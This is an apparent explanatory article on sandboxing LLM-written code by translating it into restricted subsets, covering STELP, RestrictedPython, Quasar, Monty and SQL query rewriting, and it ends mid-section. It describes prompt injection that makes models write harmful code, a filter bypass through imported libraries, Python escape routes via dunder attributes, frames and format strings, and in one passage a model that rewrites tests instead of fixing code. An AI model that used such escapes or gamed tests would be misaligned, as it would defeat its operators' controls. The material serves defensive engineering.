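# Translating LLM-generated code into a safe subset before running it

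## Why code written by a language model is restricted before it runs

Some AI systems run programs written by a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, without a person reading them first. One defence is to pass each program through a translator before it runs. The translator parses the program, rejects anything outside a small permitted part of the programming language, and turns the rest into a form that either cannot express dangerous operations or checks each one just before it happens. Recent examples include STELP, from the bank Capital One; Quasar, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University; and Monty, from the software company Pydantic. All three accept Python, which models write well.

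Running untrusted code safely was a problem before language models. Early Python documentation discussed it using the example of Grail, a web browser that ran snippets of Python from anywhere on the internet, and described a "padded cell" in which such code would run with limited permissions. According to Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*, the modules that provided the cell had known bugs, a change to Python's class system made the problems worse, and the developers withdrew the modules in version 2.3 because they gave a false sense of security.

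### Code actions

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and repeats this until it has finished a task. It acts through tools, which are functions that do things like search a database or send an email. In ordinary tool calling, the model writes one structured request, usually in JSON, that names a function and its arguments. The host, which is the application that surrounds the model and holds the real permissions, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next request.

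A code action is a short program that the model writes to act, usually by calling several tools. In an example from the documentation of Pydantic's *Monty*, the model works out how long a bar of chocolate could power a light bulb. The first of its three lines looks up the calories with a function called `nutrition`, the second converts the energy into hours, and the third prints the answer (26.7 hours for a 10-watt bulb). `nutrition` is a host function, which means that it runs in the host and the program receives only the number it returns.

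When an agent calls its tools by writing code, loops, conditions and intermediate results can stay inside the program. For example, an agent that fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows can filter it in code and read only the five rows that matter. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes this case and another in which an agent reads the descriptions of only the tools it needs, which cuts its usage from 150,000 tokens (word fragments) to 2,000.

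*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an early case that code also helps agents succeed. It tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, and code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with the next best format. Those models are long out of date, and newer results are more mixed. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON for 14 models on 309 tasks from a standard benchmark. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 models. The other three did badly enough with code to pull its average over all 14 slightly below JSON's (77.0% against 78.6%), mostly because they wrote the characters `\n` where a line break belonged.

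The gains were clearer on long tasks. When a task needed 100 separate calls, Claude Sonnet 5 failed every time with JSON and succeeded every time with code, though one of the OpenAI models managed 100 calls in either format. The functions in this benchmark only returned their arguments, so Patel and colleagues measured whether models wrote the right calls, not whether they completed real tasks. Still, a developer whose agent makes dozens of calls has a good reason to prefer code.

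A JSON request can only name a function that the host has chosen to offer, but a Python program can do anything Python can do. Anthropic notes that running code written by an agent requires a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

### How such code becomes harmful

The most obvious reason to restrict the code is that the model may make a mistake. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking program that calls a nonexistent tool and contains an infinite loop. The paper labels the loop an attack, but a model can write the same loop by accident. In ordinary software development, a reviewer or a test might catch it. STELP addresses the situation where an agent has to answer a customer within seconds and has no reviewer.

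In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in data that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a data file, and the text causes the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent itself. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in genetic sequences, puts rows of the user's data into the prompts from which a model writes code, and the paper acknowledges that a malicious input file could therefore lead to harmful code. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* showed a more direct attack, in which crafted questions to a data-analysis tool led the model to return the attacker's code and the application ran it.

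Finally, the model may pursue something its operators do not want. Training rewards behaviour and does not set a model's goals directly, so a capable model can end up with aims or habits that nobody chose. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

These causes demand different strengths of defence. A program that is unsafe by mistake is not designed to evade the restrictions, so even a crude check will stop many such programs. An attacker who uses prompt injection does look for gaps, and can test attacks at leisure if the translator is open-source. A model with unwanted aims writes the program itself and may get more than one attempt. *SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent for spatial reasoning, sends the reason for each refusal back to the model so that it can revise the code within the same step. This is sensible when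 the model has made a mistake, but it gives useful hints to a model that is trying to get around the restrictions. *SeqMaestro* similarly describes its own safeguards as making accidental or casual misuse difficult but as insufficient against a determined adversary.

### What a program can do without asking

Python makes it very easy to run a string of text as code:

```python
program = "print(open('/home/app/passwords.txt').read())"
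exec(program)
```

Suppose a language model wrote the text in the first line. The second line runs it with the built-in function `exec()`. The program needs no permission of its own to read the password file. It runs inside the host's process, and the host's user account may read the file, so `open()` succeeds. A model could write an equally short program that deletes a directory or sends the host's access keys to a stranger.

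Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) named this ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished*, meaning authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". One of their examples is the Unix `open()` function, where the caller presents no credentials and the request simply succeeds or fails. For a code action, ambient authority is all the power the program has merely because it runs in the host's process.

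Giving `exec()` a shorter list of names, one without `open`, can still leave a program ways around the restriction, partly because Python objects hold links to one another. From an ordinary object, a program can reach the object's class, and from there it may reach functions that nobody meant to give it. Gaining a power that the restriction should have denied is called an escape. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, restricts names in a similar way, lists attack routes that remain, and recommends a container as well.

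### Parsing, translation and the safe subset

A translator therefore starts by parsing the whole program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents its structure with one node for each construct, such as a call or a loop. Python documentation's *ast* covers the standard module for this. For the one-line program above, the tree has a node for the call to `print`. Its argument is a node for the call to `read`, which contains the call to `open` with the file's path as a constant. The tree omits spacing and comments, so an attacker cannot hide a call behind odd layout.

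However, the tree does not show what values the program will compute. A program can write `f = open` and later call `f`, or it can assemble the name "open" from two pieces and look it up with the function `getattr`. *SeqMaestro* blocks both tricks by refusing any reference to `open` or `getattr`, whether or not the program calls them. It then compiles the tree it inspected, without parsing the text again, so that it runs exactly the code it checked.

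A transpiler is a program that translates source code into other source code or into another high-level form. Shinde and colleagues describe the usual parts: a parser that builds the AST, a transformer that changes it into a different tree, and a generator that writes out code from the new tree. The output may be ordinary Python with checks added, or a restricted intermediate representation that a special interpreter runs in place of the model's original code. In *QUASAR*, Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the model write Python and then translate it into their language, because they found that models struggle to write that language directly, since they have not been trained on it.

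The safe subset is the part of Python that the translator accepts. Its designer can define it with an allowlist, which names what is permitted and refuses everything else, or with a denylist, which names what is forbidden and permits everything else. *SpatialClaw* uses a denylist that rejects file access, network access, `exec` and other listed patterns. A denylist lets through anything its designer forgot to forbid. An allowlist rejects harmless code that nobody thought to permit, but security engineers generally prefer it because that is the safer mistake. Some systems use both. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines. Its denylist bans nine types of syntax-tree node, including `while` loops and class definitions, and its allowlist limits which built-in functions the code can use.

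A safe subset must restrict libraries as well as syntax, because much of Python's power lies in its libraries. RestrictedPython, a long-established tool for defining such subsets, replaces Python's compiler function with a stricter one. According to its documentation, this alone is not sufficient as a sandbox because calls to libraries would still work, so the developer must also decide which functions and modules the program can access.

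### Four responses to an unsafe construct

If the translator finds a call to `open(path)` that it cannot accept as it stands, it can reject the whole program. This is simple, and it happens before any step has run, so no half-finished job is left behind. But an ordinary Python error, Mell and colleagues point out, may occur after the program has already changed something in the world. The drawback of rejection is that a useful program fails over one line. The host can then ask the model for another attempt or fall back on something simpler, as *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* does by passing the original question straight to the search function.

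The translator can also delete the offending line and run the rest, but this can change what the program does without any sign that something went wrong. Suppose a program loads a list of customers, removes everyone named in the local file `unsubscribed.txt`, and emails an offer to the rest. If the translator deletes the line that opens the file and removes those names, the remaining program is still valid, but it also sends the offer to the people who had asked not to receive it. Because of this risk, real systems mostly use the other responses.

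A guard keeps the operation but puts a check in front of it. The translator might replace `open(path)` with `guarded_open(path)`, a function that checks the path at run time and raises an error if the file is off limits. Guards are useful when reading the program isn't enough to tell whether an operation is safe, for instance when the path comes from the result of an earlier tool call. STELP, by Shinde and colleagues, combines guards with refusal. It first rejects programs outside its permitted grammar, then adds controls to the rest. A weakness of guards is that the translator must put one in front of every route to the dangerous operation.

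The remaining response is to run the program in a language that has no built-in operation for reaching files or the network. In Monty the name `open` still exists, but the interpreter contains no code that touches a file. When a program calls `open`, the interpreter can only pause and pass a description of the request to the host, which decides what to do. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains this in terms of ambient authority: if the host supplies no functions and no directories, the program cannot read a file or open a network connection, because the interpreter "implements no such operation". Quasar similarly separates a program's internal logic from its calls to the outside world. With this approach, nobody has to maintain a complete list of dangerous Python features, but someone has to write a new interpreter and make sure it is correct.

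These restrictions differ from operating-system isolation, which confines a program in a separate process, container or virtual machine, whatever its language. Isolation allows all of Python and can still hold when the language-level restriction fails. However, Shinde and colleagues object to the overhead of starting a container for each request, and a container does not by itself check whether a particular email should be sent. Translation also differs from scanning for known bad patterns, which Meta's CodeShield does with text patterns and rules. A scanner leaves the program unchanged, so anything it misses runs with the host's full authority. NVIDIA's team got past one such filter by calling functions in libraries that the approved libraries had imported, and concluded that isolation is mandatory. Not all makers of language-level restrictions agree.

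The case for translation therefore rests on evidence about particular systems. That evidence has to show whether an overlooked construct or a bug in the translator still lets a program escape the restriction. It also has to show how much harm a program can do with what it is allowed to use, because even a complete restriction leaves that question open. Pydantic promises that a program in Monty can reach only what the host gives it, but adds that it cannot promise that those things are safe. A host function that fetches any web address is an open network connection, whatever language the caller uses. Finally, the evidence has to show how much useful work is lost. A translator that refused every program would block every attack, so a figure for blocked attacks means little without a figure for the harmless programs that still run and give the right answer.

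## Checking and rewriting a program inside its own language

The most direct way to build a translator is to stay within Python: parse the program, check its syntax tree, add guards, and let the ordinary Python interpreter do the rest. STELP works like this, and so does RestrictedPython, which goes back more than 20 years. A program of four lines is enough to show how they do it:

```python
total = 0
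for price in [20, 35, 15]: total += price
send_report(total)
open("/etc/passwd")
```

The first two lines add up three prices. The third sends the total, 70, through `send_report`, a host function the developer chose to provide. The last line opens a file that lists the user accounts on a Unix computer. The task doesn't require that file, so perhaps the model read an email containing an instruction to add the line.

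### The syntax tree and the node check

Python's parser turns the program into this tree (without the smallest nodes, such as the one for each number):

```
Module
  Assign         total = 0
  For            price in [20, 35, 15]
    AugAssign    total += price
  Expr
    Call         send_report, with the argument total
  Expr
    Call         open, with the argument "/etc/passwd"
```

The names on the left are Python's names for its node types. `AugAssign` is an assignment that updates a variable, and `Expr` is an expression on a line by itself.

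A translator can now walk down the tree and check the type of each node against an allowlist. This program would pass, because the allowlist has to include assignments, loops and calls, without which an agent can do very little. The harmful fourth line has the same shape as the useful third line, an `Expr` that contains a `Call`, and differs only in the name and the argument. A check on node types can rule out whole kinds of syntax, such as class definitions, but the translator needs separate rules for names.

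The developer writes two configurations for STELP. The grammar configuration specifies which constructs, built-in functions and modules a program may use. The tools configuration lists the host functions it may call and the conditions for calling each one, such as a time limit. Language models sometimes invent a function or pass the wrong arguments to a real one, and the tools configuration is meant to catch both mistakes. The right settings depend on the job. For example, Shinde and colleagues suggest that a developer might ban imports of outside packages for an agent, and network sockets for a system that writes software.

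For their safety benchmark, they wrote one configuration by hand. They started from the fewest permissions that would let the benchmark's harmless programs run, and then tuned it slightly:

| Setting | Value in the test configuration |
|---|---|
| Statements | function definitions, `return`, assignment, updates such as `+=`, `for`, `while`, `if`, `try`, `assert`, `import`, `from … import`, `pass`, `break` |
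| Expressions | constants, names, lists, tuples, sets, dictionaries, arithmetic, logic, comparisons, calls, attributes, subscripts, `lambda`, conditional expressions, list and dictionary comprehensions, generator expressions |
| Built-in functions | `abs`, `all`, `any`, `bin`, `chr`, `dict`, `enumerate`, `filter`, `float`, `isinstance`, `len`, `list`, `max`, `min`, `ord`, `print`, `range`, `reversed`, `round`, `set`, `sorted`, `str`, `sum`, `tuple`, `zip` |
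| Modules | `collections`, `copy`, `hashlib`, `math`, `random`, `re`, `string`, `typing` |
| Blocked in the tree | calls to `exec` and `eval`; `while True` |
| Limits | 100,000 loop iterations; loops nested 5 deep; call stack 20 deep; 200 milliseconds |

The built-in functions do not include `open`, `getattr` or `type`, and the modules do not include `os` or `socket`, which give access to the operating system and the network. The built-ins also leave out `exec` and `eval`, so calls to them would fail anyway, and the separate rule against them only makes STELP refuse the program before it starts.

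The rule against `while True` is cruder. It also makes STELP reject harmless loops, since programmers often write `while True` for a loop that ends with a `break`. An attacker can get past the rule by writing `while 1 == 1`, but that loop then runs into the limit on iterations or time.

These limits suit small exercises. The call stack is the set of function calls in progress, so a function that calls itself once for each item in a list would fail on a list of 30 items. 200 milliseconds is also short for a program that has to wait for an airline's booking service. A developer who uses STELP for an agent would presumably raise several limits, and each increase would also let a hostile program do more.

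### One function for each type of node

If the tree passes these checks, STELP walks through it and runs the program one statement at a time. It has a separate function for each type of node. For `x = 1 + 3`, the function for assignments calls the function for arithmetic, which gets the two constants, adds them and returns 4. STELP then records that `x` is 4. It doesn't write out a complete new program and run it afterwards, as a typical transpiler would, but combines the two steps. In simplified form, with names modelled on the paper's `execute_Call()`, the four-line program becomes:

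```python
total = execute_Constant(0)
for price in execute_For([20, 35, 15]):
    total = execute_AugAssign(total, "+=", price)
execute_Call("send_report", total)
execute_Call("open", "/etc/passwd")
```

The program's logic is unchanged, but every operation now goes through a STELP function. `execute_For` can count the iterations and stop the loop if there are too many. `execute_Call` looks up each name in the configurations before it calls anything.

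On the fourth line of this output, `execute_Call` finds `send_report` among the permitted tools. STELP routes every tool call through a proxy, a separate service that runs the tool in isolation, to reduce the risk of leaking sensitive data. Presumably this works because any password or access key the tool needs can stay in the proxy, where the program can't reach it.

STELP also puts a time limit on each tool call and retries failed calls, waiting longer after each attempt. The developer sets these controls for each tool, and the model's code does not need to mention them. This is convenient for a tool that only looks something up, but the paper does not discuss the risk of automatically retrying a tool that acts on the world. If `send_report` sends the report but its confirmation arrives just after the time limit, STELP would count the call as a failure and send the report again. The developer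 would have to turn off retries for such a tool or make sure it ignores duplicates.

### Effects that come before the refusal

When the program reaches its last line, `execute_Call` looks up `open`. It is neither a permitted tool nor a permitted built-in, so STELP raises an error and stops without opening the file, but the program has already sent the report.

The paper itself gives an example with the same feature. A program searches Wikipedia, adds the result to a database, and then uses the function `__import__` to open a network connection. STELP blocks the last step only when execution reaches it, after the database has already changed. The benchmark on which STELP blocked every unsafe program can't reveal this problem, because its programs call no tools.

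STELP could refuse `open` before the program starts by checking all the calls in the tree, as it already does for `exec` and `eval`. But this check would also reject programs in which the forbidden line never runs. If the last line were `if total < 0: open("errors.log")`, the program would be harmless for any list of ordinary prices, and STELP's current approach would let it finish.

A program that passes the check of its tree can still stop partway through its job. It may hit the time limit between two tool calls, or a guard may reject a value the program has just computed. A developer who needs all of the calls to take effect or none of them must use another method, such as having the host collect the calls and carry them out only after the program finishes. That method doesn't work for programs that need the result of one call to decide on the next.

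When STELP refuses a program, it collects the error, its location and the rule the program broke to help the model write a better one. A second language model (Llama 3 70B in the paper's tests) receives the code, the console output and the last values of the variables, and writes a short explanation in plain English. It is prompted to sort errors into categories such as "Tool Not Allowed" and "Infinite loop". In the paper's sample answer, it explains that `__import__` is forbidden and asks for a new version without it. The model that wrote the program then tries again. STELP also keeps structured logs for auditors.

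The new version of the four-line program would probably omit only the last line. It would run from the beginning, so the customer would receive a second report. Shinde and colleagues describe no mechanism for undoing or skipping calls that have already succeeded, so the repair works best for programs that only compute or look things up.

The explanation could also be wrong if the console output contains text from an attacker, since the second model reads that output. But whatever the model advises, the new program has to pass the same checks as the old one, so the attacker might get another attempt but wouldn't get more permissions.

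### RestrictedPython's guards

RestrictedPython developed alongside Zope, a web application server whose users could write small Python scripts through a browser. It is still in use. RestrictedPython's *Changes* lists releases from 2004 to May 2026, including a nearly complete rewrite in 2019.

RestrictedPython changes a program before it runs. It parses the source code, replaces some of the nodes in the syntax tree, and passes the new tree to Python's own `compile()` function, which produces bytecode, the compact instructions that the interpreter executes. The host then runs the bytecode with `exec()` and a limited set of names. Because Python itself generates the bytecode, it is always compatible with the installed interpreter.

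The part that changes the tree has a method for each permitted type of node. According to RestrictedPython's *Contributing*, a type without a method is refused by default, so new Python syntax is forbidden until a maintainer permits it. For each new version of Python, the maintainers compare the grammar with the old one, write tests, and decide how to handle each new node. They can still decide wrongly. In 2022 they permitted `except*`, a new form of error handling, and in 2025 they withdrew it because of a possible escape.

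After RestrictedPython has rewritten it, the four-line program looks like this:

```python
total = 0
for price in _getiter_([20, 35, 15]):
    total = _inplacevar_("+=", total, price)
send_report(total)
open("/etc/passwd")
```

The two names with underscores are guards. RestrictedPython inserts the calls to them, and the host supplies the functions. `_getiter_` receives whatever the program loops over and can refuse or wrap it. RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* explains that loops need this function, so if the host doesn't define it, they fail with an error instead of running unguarded.

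The guard on `+=` applies even when `total` is a number, because the syntax tree doesn't show what `total` is. According to a comment in Zope's SVN log, a program might get hold of a database object that supports `+=`, and could then change the stored data without an ordinary write.

RestrictedPython compiles the last line unchanged, and the line fails only when it runs. RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* demonstrates this with the same file. The host leaves `open` out of the permitted built-ins, so running the code raises an error that the name is not defined. Under RestrictedPython, too, the program would therefore send its report before it failed. RestrictedPython does reject some other constructs at compile time, returning a list of errors instead of usable code. A program with one of those constructs on its last line would never start, so it would not send its report.

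The most important guards deal with objects that the host hands to the program, such as a customer's record. Seaver (2004), in *CVS*, recorded changes to Zope after a security audit, and included pairs of code before and after the rewrite. These are some of them:

| In the program | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| `x.y` | `_getattr_(x, 'y')` |
| `x[0]` | `_getitem_(x, 0)` |
| `x.y = "bar"` | `_write_(x).y = "bar"` |
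| `del x[0]` | `del _write_(x)[0]` |
| `foo(*a)` | `_apply_(foo, *a)` |

A longer example in RestrictedPython's documentation puts several guards to work on one line. The original reads an attribute of `x`, adds the first item of `x`, and stores the result back in the attribute:

```python
x.foo = x.foo + x[0]
```

The rewrite, slightly simplified, is:

```python
_write_(x).foo = _getattr_(x, 'foo') + _getitem_(x, 0)
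```

Python evaluates the right-hand side first. `_getattr_` receives the object and the name `foo`, and returns the value or raises an error. `_getitem_` does the same for item 0. Python adds the two values and then calls `_write_` with the object. If the program is allowed to change this object, `_write_` returns it and the assignment goes ahead. Otherwise, `_write_` raises an error and the object stays unchanged.

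The guards run during execution, so unlike a list of permitted node types, they can base their decisions on the specific object and user. For example, a host could let one user's script only read a record and let another user's script change it, even if both scripts contain the same line.

The last row of the table shows how hard it is to find every route. In Python, `foo(*a)` calls `foo` with each item of `a` as a separate argument. A program that defines its own `foo` can therefore get the items without writing `a[0]` or a loop, which avoids the guards on both. A comment in Seaver's code describes this as "a devious way to extract values". The audit found several such gaps, and `_apply_` closes this one.

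Seaver also added a check for mistakes in the rewriting. After compiling a program, the tests searched the bytecode for instructions that read an attribute, read an item or changed an object without a guard. This is a good check because it examines what the interpreter will execute and doesn't depend on thinking of every way to write an unguarded operation in source code. The 2019 rewrite removed the checker with the rest of the old code, though the project also raised its ordinary test coverage to 100% in that release.

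Safety depends on what the host's guards do. A printing example in the documentation sets `_getattr_` to Python's ordinary `getattr`. This is fine for a demonstration, but a host that copied it would have a guard that blocks nothing. The rewrites in the table also don't limit how long a program runs. An endless `while` loop that touches no objects calls none of these guards, so a host needs its own time limit.

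### Why attribute access is the hard case

An attribute in Python is a name that comes after a dot, as in `customer.name`. Methods are attributes too, so the simplest rule, forbidding all attributes, would stop a program from using `text.upper()` to turn a string into capitals or `items.append(x)` to add to a list.

The trouble is where other attributes lead. Python's *Data model* explains that all data in a program consists of objects, and that "even code is represented by objects". Many of the links between these objects are ordinary attributes. Starting from an empty tuple, which is about as harmless as a value can be, a program can write:

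```python
().__class__.__base__
```

The first attribute leads to the class of all tuples. The second leads to `object`, the class from which every other class descends. From there, another attribute leads to the classes that the process has loaded, including ones that belong to the host or to Python's libraries. Classes contain functions, and a function written in Python has a `__globals__` attribute that holds all the global variables of the module it came from. If that module has imported `os`, the program can now reach the operating system without using `import` or `open`, even if the host has removed both names.

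RestrictedPython guards every attribute access because attributes of "safe" objects can offer an indirect way out. The reason isn't obvious even to experts. In *zope.security.untrustedpython compiler*, Eby (2005) asked the Zope developers why a related compiler turned attribute access into `getattr` calls, and wondered if this was left over from an older version. Eby soon found the explanation in the documentation.

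Most of the dangerous attributes have names that begin with an underscore, so RestrictedPython rejects such names when it compiles the program. Its test suite includes a program that sets `some_ob._some_attr`, which should produce an error giving the line number and the reason. The expression with the empty tuple fails at the same stage.

A program can also hide an attribute name from a check of the tree, either by assembling it from pieces for `getattr` or by using string formatting. In Python, `"{0.__class__}".format(x)` looks up the `__class__` attribute of `x`, but the tree contains only a string and a call to a harmless-looking method. The default `_getattr_` guard therefore refuses both names that start with an underscore and the `format` method of strings.

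Some attributes are dangerous even though their names don't start with an underscore. A generator, an object that produces values one at a time, has a `gi_frame` attribute. This attribute gives access to a frame, the interpreter's record of a function in progress, and a program can use frames to reach variables outside itself. RestrictedPython's *test_inspect.py* checks that the compiler also rejects `gi_frame`. The maintainers keep a list of such attributes and have to review it for each new version of Python.

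RestrictedPython uses an allowlist for syntax but a denylist for attribute names, so programs can use a new attribute that leads to a frame until somebody forbids it. An allowlist of attributes would be safer, but somebody would have to write one for every type of object that a program might touch. A host that gives programs only a few types of object can implement these allowlists in its own `_getattr_`.

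STELP faces the same difficulty. Its test configuration permits attributes and doesn't list any forbidden attribute names. In one of the paper's examples, STELP blocks a call to a method with double underscores, so it must have some rule, but Shinde and colleagues don't state it. The rule matters because STELP runs inside an ordinary Python process, and a program that got past the rule could reach everything that the process can.

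### Rewriting a database query

SQL, the query language of most databases, is easier to restrict because a value in a query has no attributes that lead back to the database's internals, and the query must name the tables it reads. Shinde and colleagues plan to extend STELP to SQL, but others have already built tools that rewrite LLM-generated queries.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, did this for chatbots that answer questions from a database. Suppose the table `users` holds everybody's email address, and the user with number 5 persuades the chatbot to ask for all of them:

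```sql
SELECT email FROM users
```

The rewriter replaces the name of the table with a subquery, which is a query inside another query:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The inner query selects the rows that belong to user 5, and the outer query performs the operation the model generated on those rows only. The chatbot therefore receives only the user's own address. The user's prompts can't affect this restriction, because the rewriter processes only the query. The number 5 has to come from the user's login, because if the model supplied it, the user could ask the model for a different number.

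A developer lists the sensitive tables and a condition for each. The rewriter then parses the query and replaces every occurrence of those tables. Pedro and colleagues took the idea from views, stored queries that people can use as if they were tables. Databases handle a view by substituting its definition into the query.

In a test with an online bookshop, the method took 1.87 milliseconds on average, while the chatbot took between 1.6 and 5.2 seconds to answer a question. The method stopped both attacks in the test that tried to read other users' data.

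Rewriting does not protect against changes to the data, because a query that deletes the table contains no `SELECT` for the rewriter to narrow. Pedro and colleagues therefore connect the chatbot to the database through a read-only account, so the database rejects the deletion. Rewriting also does not protect against malicious text in rows that the user is allowed to see, such as a product review that contains instructions for the chatbot.

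Like deleting a line from a Python program, rewriting a query can also produce a wrong answer that looks normal. If user 5 asks how many customers the shop has, the rewritten query counts one row, and the chatbot may report that the shop has one customer. This is much better than a leak, but an error message would be less misleading. A developer can reduce the problem by telling the model which tables are filtered, or by refusing questions that need the whole table.

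*Schema-First Retrieval* (Agrawal and Indukuri, 2026) combines rewriting with refusal in a system that answers questions about business data. The system parses the queries the model writes and refuses any that mention a table the user has no right to see. It also adds a condition on the rows to every `SELECT` that uses a protected table. The experiments measure whether the system finds the right tables and produces working queries, but they don't test the access control against attacks.

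They add the condition to the syntax tree and not to the text of the query, because text-based rewriters get confused by subqueries, joins and names that stand for more than one thing. Even a simple query shows the danger. Suppose the model writes this:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = 'Alice' OR name = 'Bob'
```

A rewriter that added `AND user_id = 5` to the end would leak Alice's address to everybody, because SQL applies `AND` before `OR` and the new condition would restrict only the part about Bob. In a syntax tree, the rewriter can keep the whole original condition as one branch and join it to the new condition with `AND`.

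Instead of rewriting such queries, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) uses a second language model to check each one against the access policy and decide whether the user may run it. This works for policies that are hard to write as a condition on rows, but the second model can make mistakes. Pedro and colleagues used a second model to inspect query results for hidden instructions, and warned that an attacker might manipulate that model as well. When a simple condition is enough, a rewriter is the better choice because it applies the condition every time.

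*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) applies its rules earlier, while the model is still writing the query. A language model produces text one token at a time, and constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a rule from the choices at each step. Here the rules restrict which columns a query can access. Filtering rows doesn't do this. The subquery for user 5, for example, contains `SELECT *`, which returns every column of the row, including any that the shop keeps for internal use. The disadvantage is that the developer has to control how the model picks its tokens, and a company that rents a model over the internet often can't.

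All these methods govern what a query may read, but some rules govern what happens to the data afterward. *Data Flow Control* (2026) gives the example of a financial analyst who may look at advisory data and at trading data but may not combine them, because that could lead to insider trading. Each query would be acceptable by itself. The paper proposes that the database enforce this rule by tracking where each result came from.

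But an agent often takes the result out of the database and works on it in Python, where the database can no longer track it. A program might legitimately read a customer's address, then pass it to `send_report` on the next line. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) suggests attaching labels that stay with data as it moves between tools, and checking them before each tool call, file write or network request. A translator for Python already adds guards before some of these operations, so it could check the labels there, but it would also have to carry them through every calculation in between.

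## Translating a program into a language with fewer operations

STELP and RestrictedPython run the model's program in the same process as the real `open` function, so their checks have to stop the program from reaching it. Quasar and Monty leave such operations out of the language. A compiler translates Python into Quasar's tiny language, while Monty keeps Python's syntax but runs it on a new interpreter.

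### Quasar's seven operations

A Quasar program is a list of statements that ends with `return`. Each statement gives a name to the result of one operation, and a program can't define the same name twice. Mell and colleagues give the language these operations:

| Operation | Written as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | `prim c` | a fixed Python value, such as `5` or `"foo"` |
| Variable | `x` | the value that already has the name `x` |
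| Tuple | `(x, y)` | several values grouped into one |
| Projection | `proj i x` | item number `i` of the tuple `x` |
| External call | `f x` | whatever the host function `f` returns for `x` |
| Fold | `fold w x block` | the final value after running `block` on each item of the list `w`, starting from `x` |
| Conditional | `if x block1 block2` | the result of `block1` if `x` is true, and otherwise of `block2` |

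A block is a small program with one input. The grammar also includes a placeholder, which the interpreter inserts while the program runs, for a call that has started but not finished.

Only an external call can affect anything outside the program. The table has no operation for importing a module, reading an attribute or running a string as code. It also has no addition, so `a + b` has to become a call to an external function that adds two numbers.

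The grammar also has no `while`. A fold runs its block once for each item in a list, and lists are finite, so a program in this grammar can't loop forever. But three nested folds, each over 10,000 items, would run the innermost block a trillion times, so the host still needs a time limit.

### Turning `if` and `for` into expressions

Python programs change their variables all the time, while a Quasar variable keeps its first value. The compiler has to remove the changes without altering what the program does. In a straight run of statements it can simply use a new name for each new value. An `if` is harder, because the change may or may not happen:

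```python
label = "normal"
if total > 100:
    label = "large"
```

The compiler turns each branch into a function that returns the value `label` should have afterwards. Here is the result in Python syntax:

```python
label0 = "normal"
def then_case(): return "large"
def else_case(): return label0
label1 = then_case() if total > 100 else else_case()
```

In the first version, `if` is an instruction that sometimes changes a variable. In the second it is an expression with a value, like the `if` in Quasar. The original program has no `else`, but the translation needs one because `label1` must get a value either way. If `big` holds the result of the comparison, the last line in Quasar is:

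```
label1 ← if big { u ⇒ new ← prim "large"; return new } { u ⇒ return label0 }
```

The input `u` is an empty tuple, since neither branch needs any input.

A `for` loop becomes a fold, which Python programmers know as `reduce`. The compiler finds the variables that the loop might change, and the fold passes their values from each round to the next. In the loop that adds up prices, the only such variable is `total`. If the loop also counted the prices, the fold would pass a tuple of the total and the count, and the block would return a new tuple each round.

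### The price program in Quasar

The four-line program that adds up three prices, sends the total and then tries to open `/etc/passwd` looks like this after translation by hand:

```
start  ← prim 0
prices ← prim [20, 35, 15]
total  ← fold prices start { pair ⇒
           sofar ← proj 1 pair
           price ← proj 2 pair
           both  ← (sofar, price)
           sum   ← add both
           return sum }
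sent   ← send_report total
path   ← prim "/etc/passwd"
file   ← open path
return total
```

On each round, `pair` contains the total so far and the next price. The block could pass `pair` directly to `add`, but the longer version shows how projection works. The original program returns nothing, but a Quasar program must return something, so this one returns the total.

The interpreter runs a program by rewriting it, one rule at a time, until no rule applies. The internal rules deal with the program's own logic. They replace a variable with the one it stands for, take an item out of a tuple, choose a branch when the condition is known, and unroll a fold into copies of its block. After the interpreter has unrolled this fold and tidied up, the middle of the program is:

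```
sum1 ← add (0, 20)
sum2 ← add (sum1, 35)
sum3 ← add (sum2, 15)
sent ← send_report sum3
```

The internal rules don't affect the outside world, so the interpreter can apply them in any order. The single external rule handles calls. When a call's arguments are known, the interpreter starts the function in a separate thread of ordinary Python, and the rule later puts the function's result into the program. `sum1` becomes 20, `sum2` becomes 55 and `sum3` becomes 70, and `send_report` then has the argument it needs.

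Every effect goes through an external call, so a developer can add a control at that one point. Mell and colleagues use such a control to collect several calls and ask the user to approve them together.

Translation also lets a compiler reject the call to `open` early. The grammar allows calls only to functions in the set of external functions. If the host has left `open` out of that set, the translated text isn't a valid Quasar program, and the compiler can reject it before the customer receives a report. Like any early check, this also rejects programs in which the forbidden call would never run.

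If the host does offer `open`, the translation above has a flaw. `open` needs only the path, which is known from the start, so the interpreter could call it before `send_report` or even before the loop. The order doesn't matter for these two calls, but it would for a program that saves a file and then emails it. The compiler can fix this by passing an extra value from each call to the next:

```
(s1, sent) ← send_report (s0, total)
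(s2, file) ← open (s1, path)
```

`open` now needs `s1`, which does not exist until `send_report` has finished.

### From Python to Quasar

The form of Quasar that the interpreter takes as input is unfamiliar to models and much harder to read than the hand translation. It consists of nested tuples with numbers in place of variable names, so in one example a call to the method `.find` appears as a call to number 77.

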